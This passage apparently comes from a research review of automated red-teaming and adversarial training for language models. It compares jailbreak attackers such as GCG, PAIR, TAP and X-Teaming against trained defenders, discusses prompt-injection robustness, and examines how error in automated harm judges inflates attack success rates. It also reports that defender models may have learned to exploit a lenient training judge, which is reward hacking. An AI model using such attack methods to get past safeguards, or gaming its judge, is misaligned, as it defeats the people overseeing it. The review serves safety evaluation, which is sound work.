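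It is also useful to test defenders against attackers they weren't trained on. In the GFlowNet experiments, defenders tuned on one attacker's prompts remained vulnerable to another's. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that its attacks became less varied during joint training and that two recent remedies didn't help. It warns that this loss of variety may leave the defender weaker against unfamiliar attacks.

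Wallace and colleagues try to avoid the problem by training GPT-Red against a varied population of defenders. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model against prompt injection so far. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved". OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to evaluate its models, but because GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, tests by people or unrelated attackers are stronger evidence of that model's robustness.

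#### A narrow set of allowed prompts

GCG's 25.3% success rate against AdvGame suggests that the readability limit left a substantial weakness, but GCG might also succeed more often than PAIR and TAP because it uses the defender's gradients to search better. Running GCG with a readability filter on the same defender would separate the two explanations. If its success rate fell to about 10%, the limit would explain most of the difference, whereas a rate near 25% would mean that the training attacker had missed many readable exploits.

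X-Teaming's success against Self-RedTeam also has more than one possible explanation. It could come from using several turns, from having a stronger planner, GPT-4o, or from making ten plans per request. Limiting X-Teaming to one turn would show how much of its 80% success rate on the 7B model depends on longer conversations.

#### Judge error

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful. Human labelers found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other widely used judges on a balanced selection of these responses, and the judges did only slightly better than chance across different attacks and models. The 22% doesn't apply to every experiment, because many of the responses came from attacks that make many tries, which give a judge more chances to make a mistake.

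Repeated tries make even a small error rate important. If a judge wrongly marks a share $f$ of harmless responses as harmful, and makes each mistake independently, an attack that never works still has an apparent success rate of

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

within $k$ tries. With $f$ = 1.2% and ten tries, this is 11.4%, about the same as the success rate of AdvGame's attacker against its own defender. That rate could therefore be mostly real or mostly error. AdvGame's habit of deflecting may add to the uncertainty, because a deflection discusses the topic of the request and is easier to mistake for compliance than a flat refusal.

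When the judge used in training makes errors, rewards can rise without the defender becoming harder to attack. When Paulus and colleagues' judge scored each response separately, the rewards looked better than when it judged responses in pairs, but the finished defender was easier to attack. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit it. Liu and colleagues tested for this in Self-RedTeam by training a second defender with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. It did better than the first on 8 of 11 safety measures, including those scored by WildGuard, the first defender's training judge. This makes it unlikely that Self-RedTeam's gains come mainly from exploiting WildGuard.

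Judge error can't easily explain the largest differences between attacks on the same defender, such as 88% for the diffusion attack and 4% for GCG against the continuous-search defender. But it could explain differences of a few points, including those between PAIR, TAP and AdvGame's own attacker. Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several apparently successful responses for each request, to raise the chance that at least one is actually harmful. They had people label only responses that a judge had marked as harmful, so estimating how often judges miss real harm would require people to check a random sample of the responses marked safe as well.
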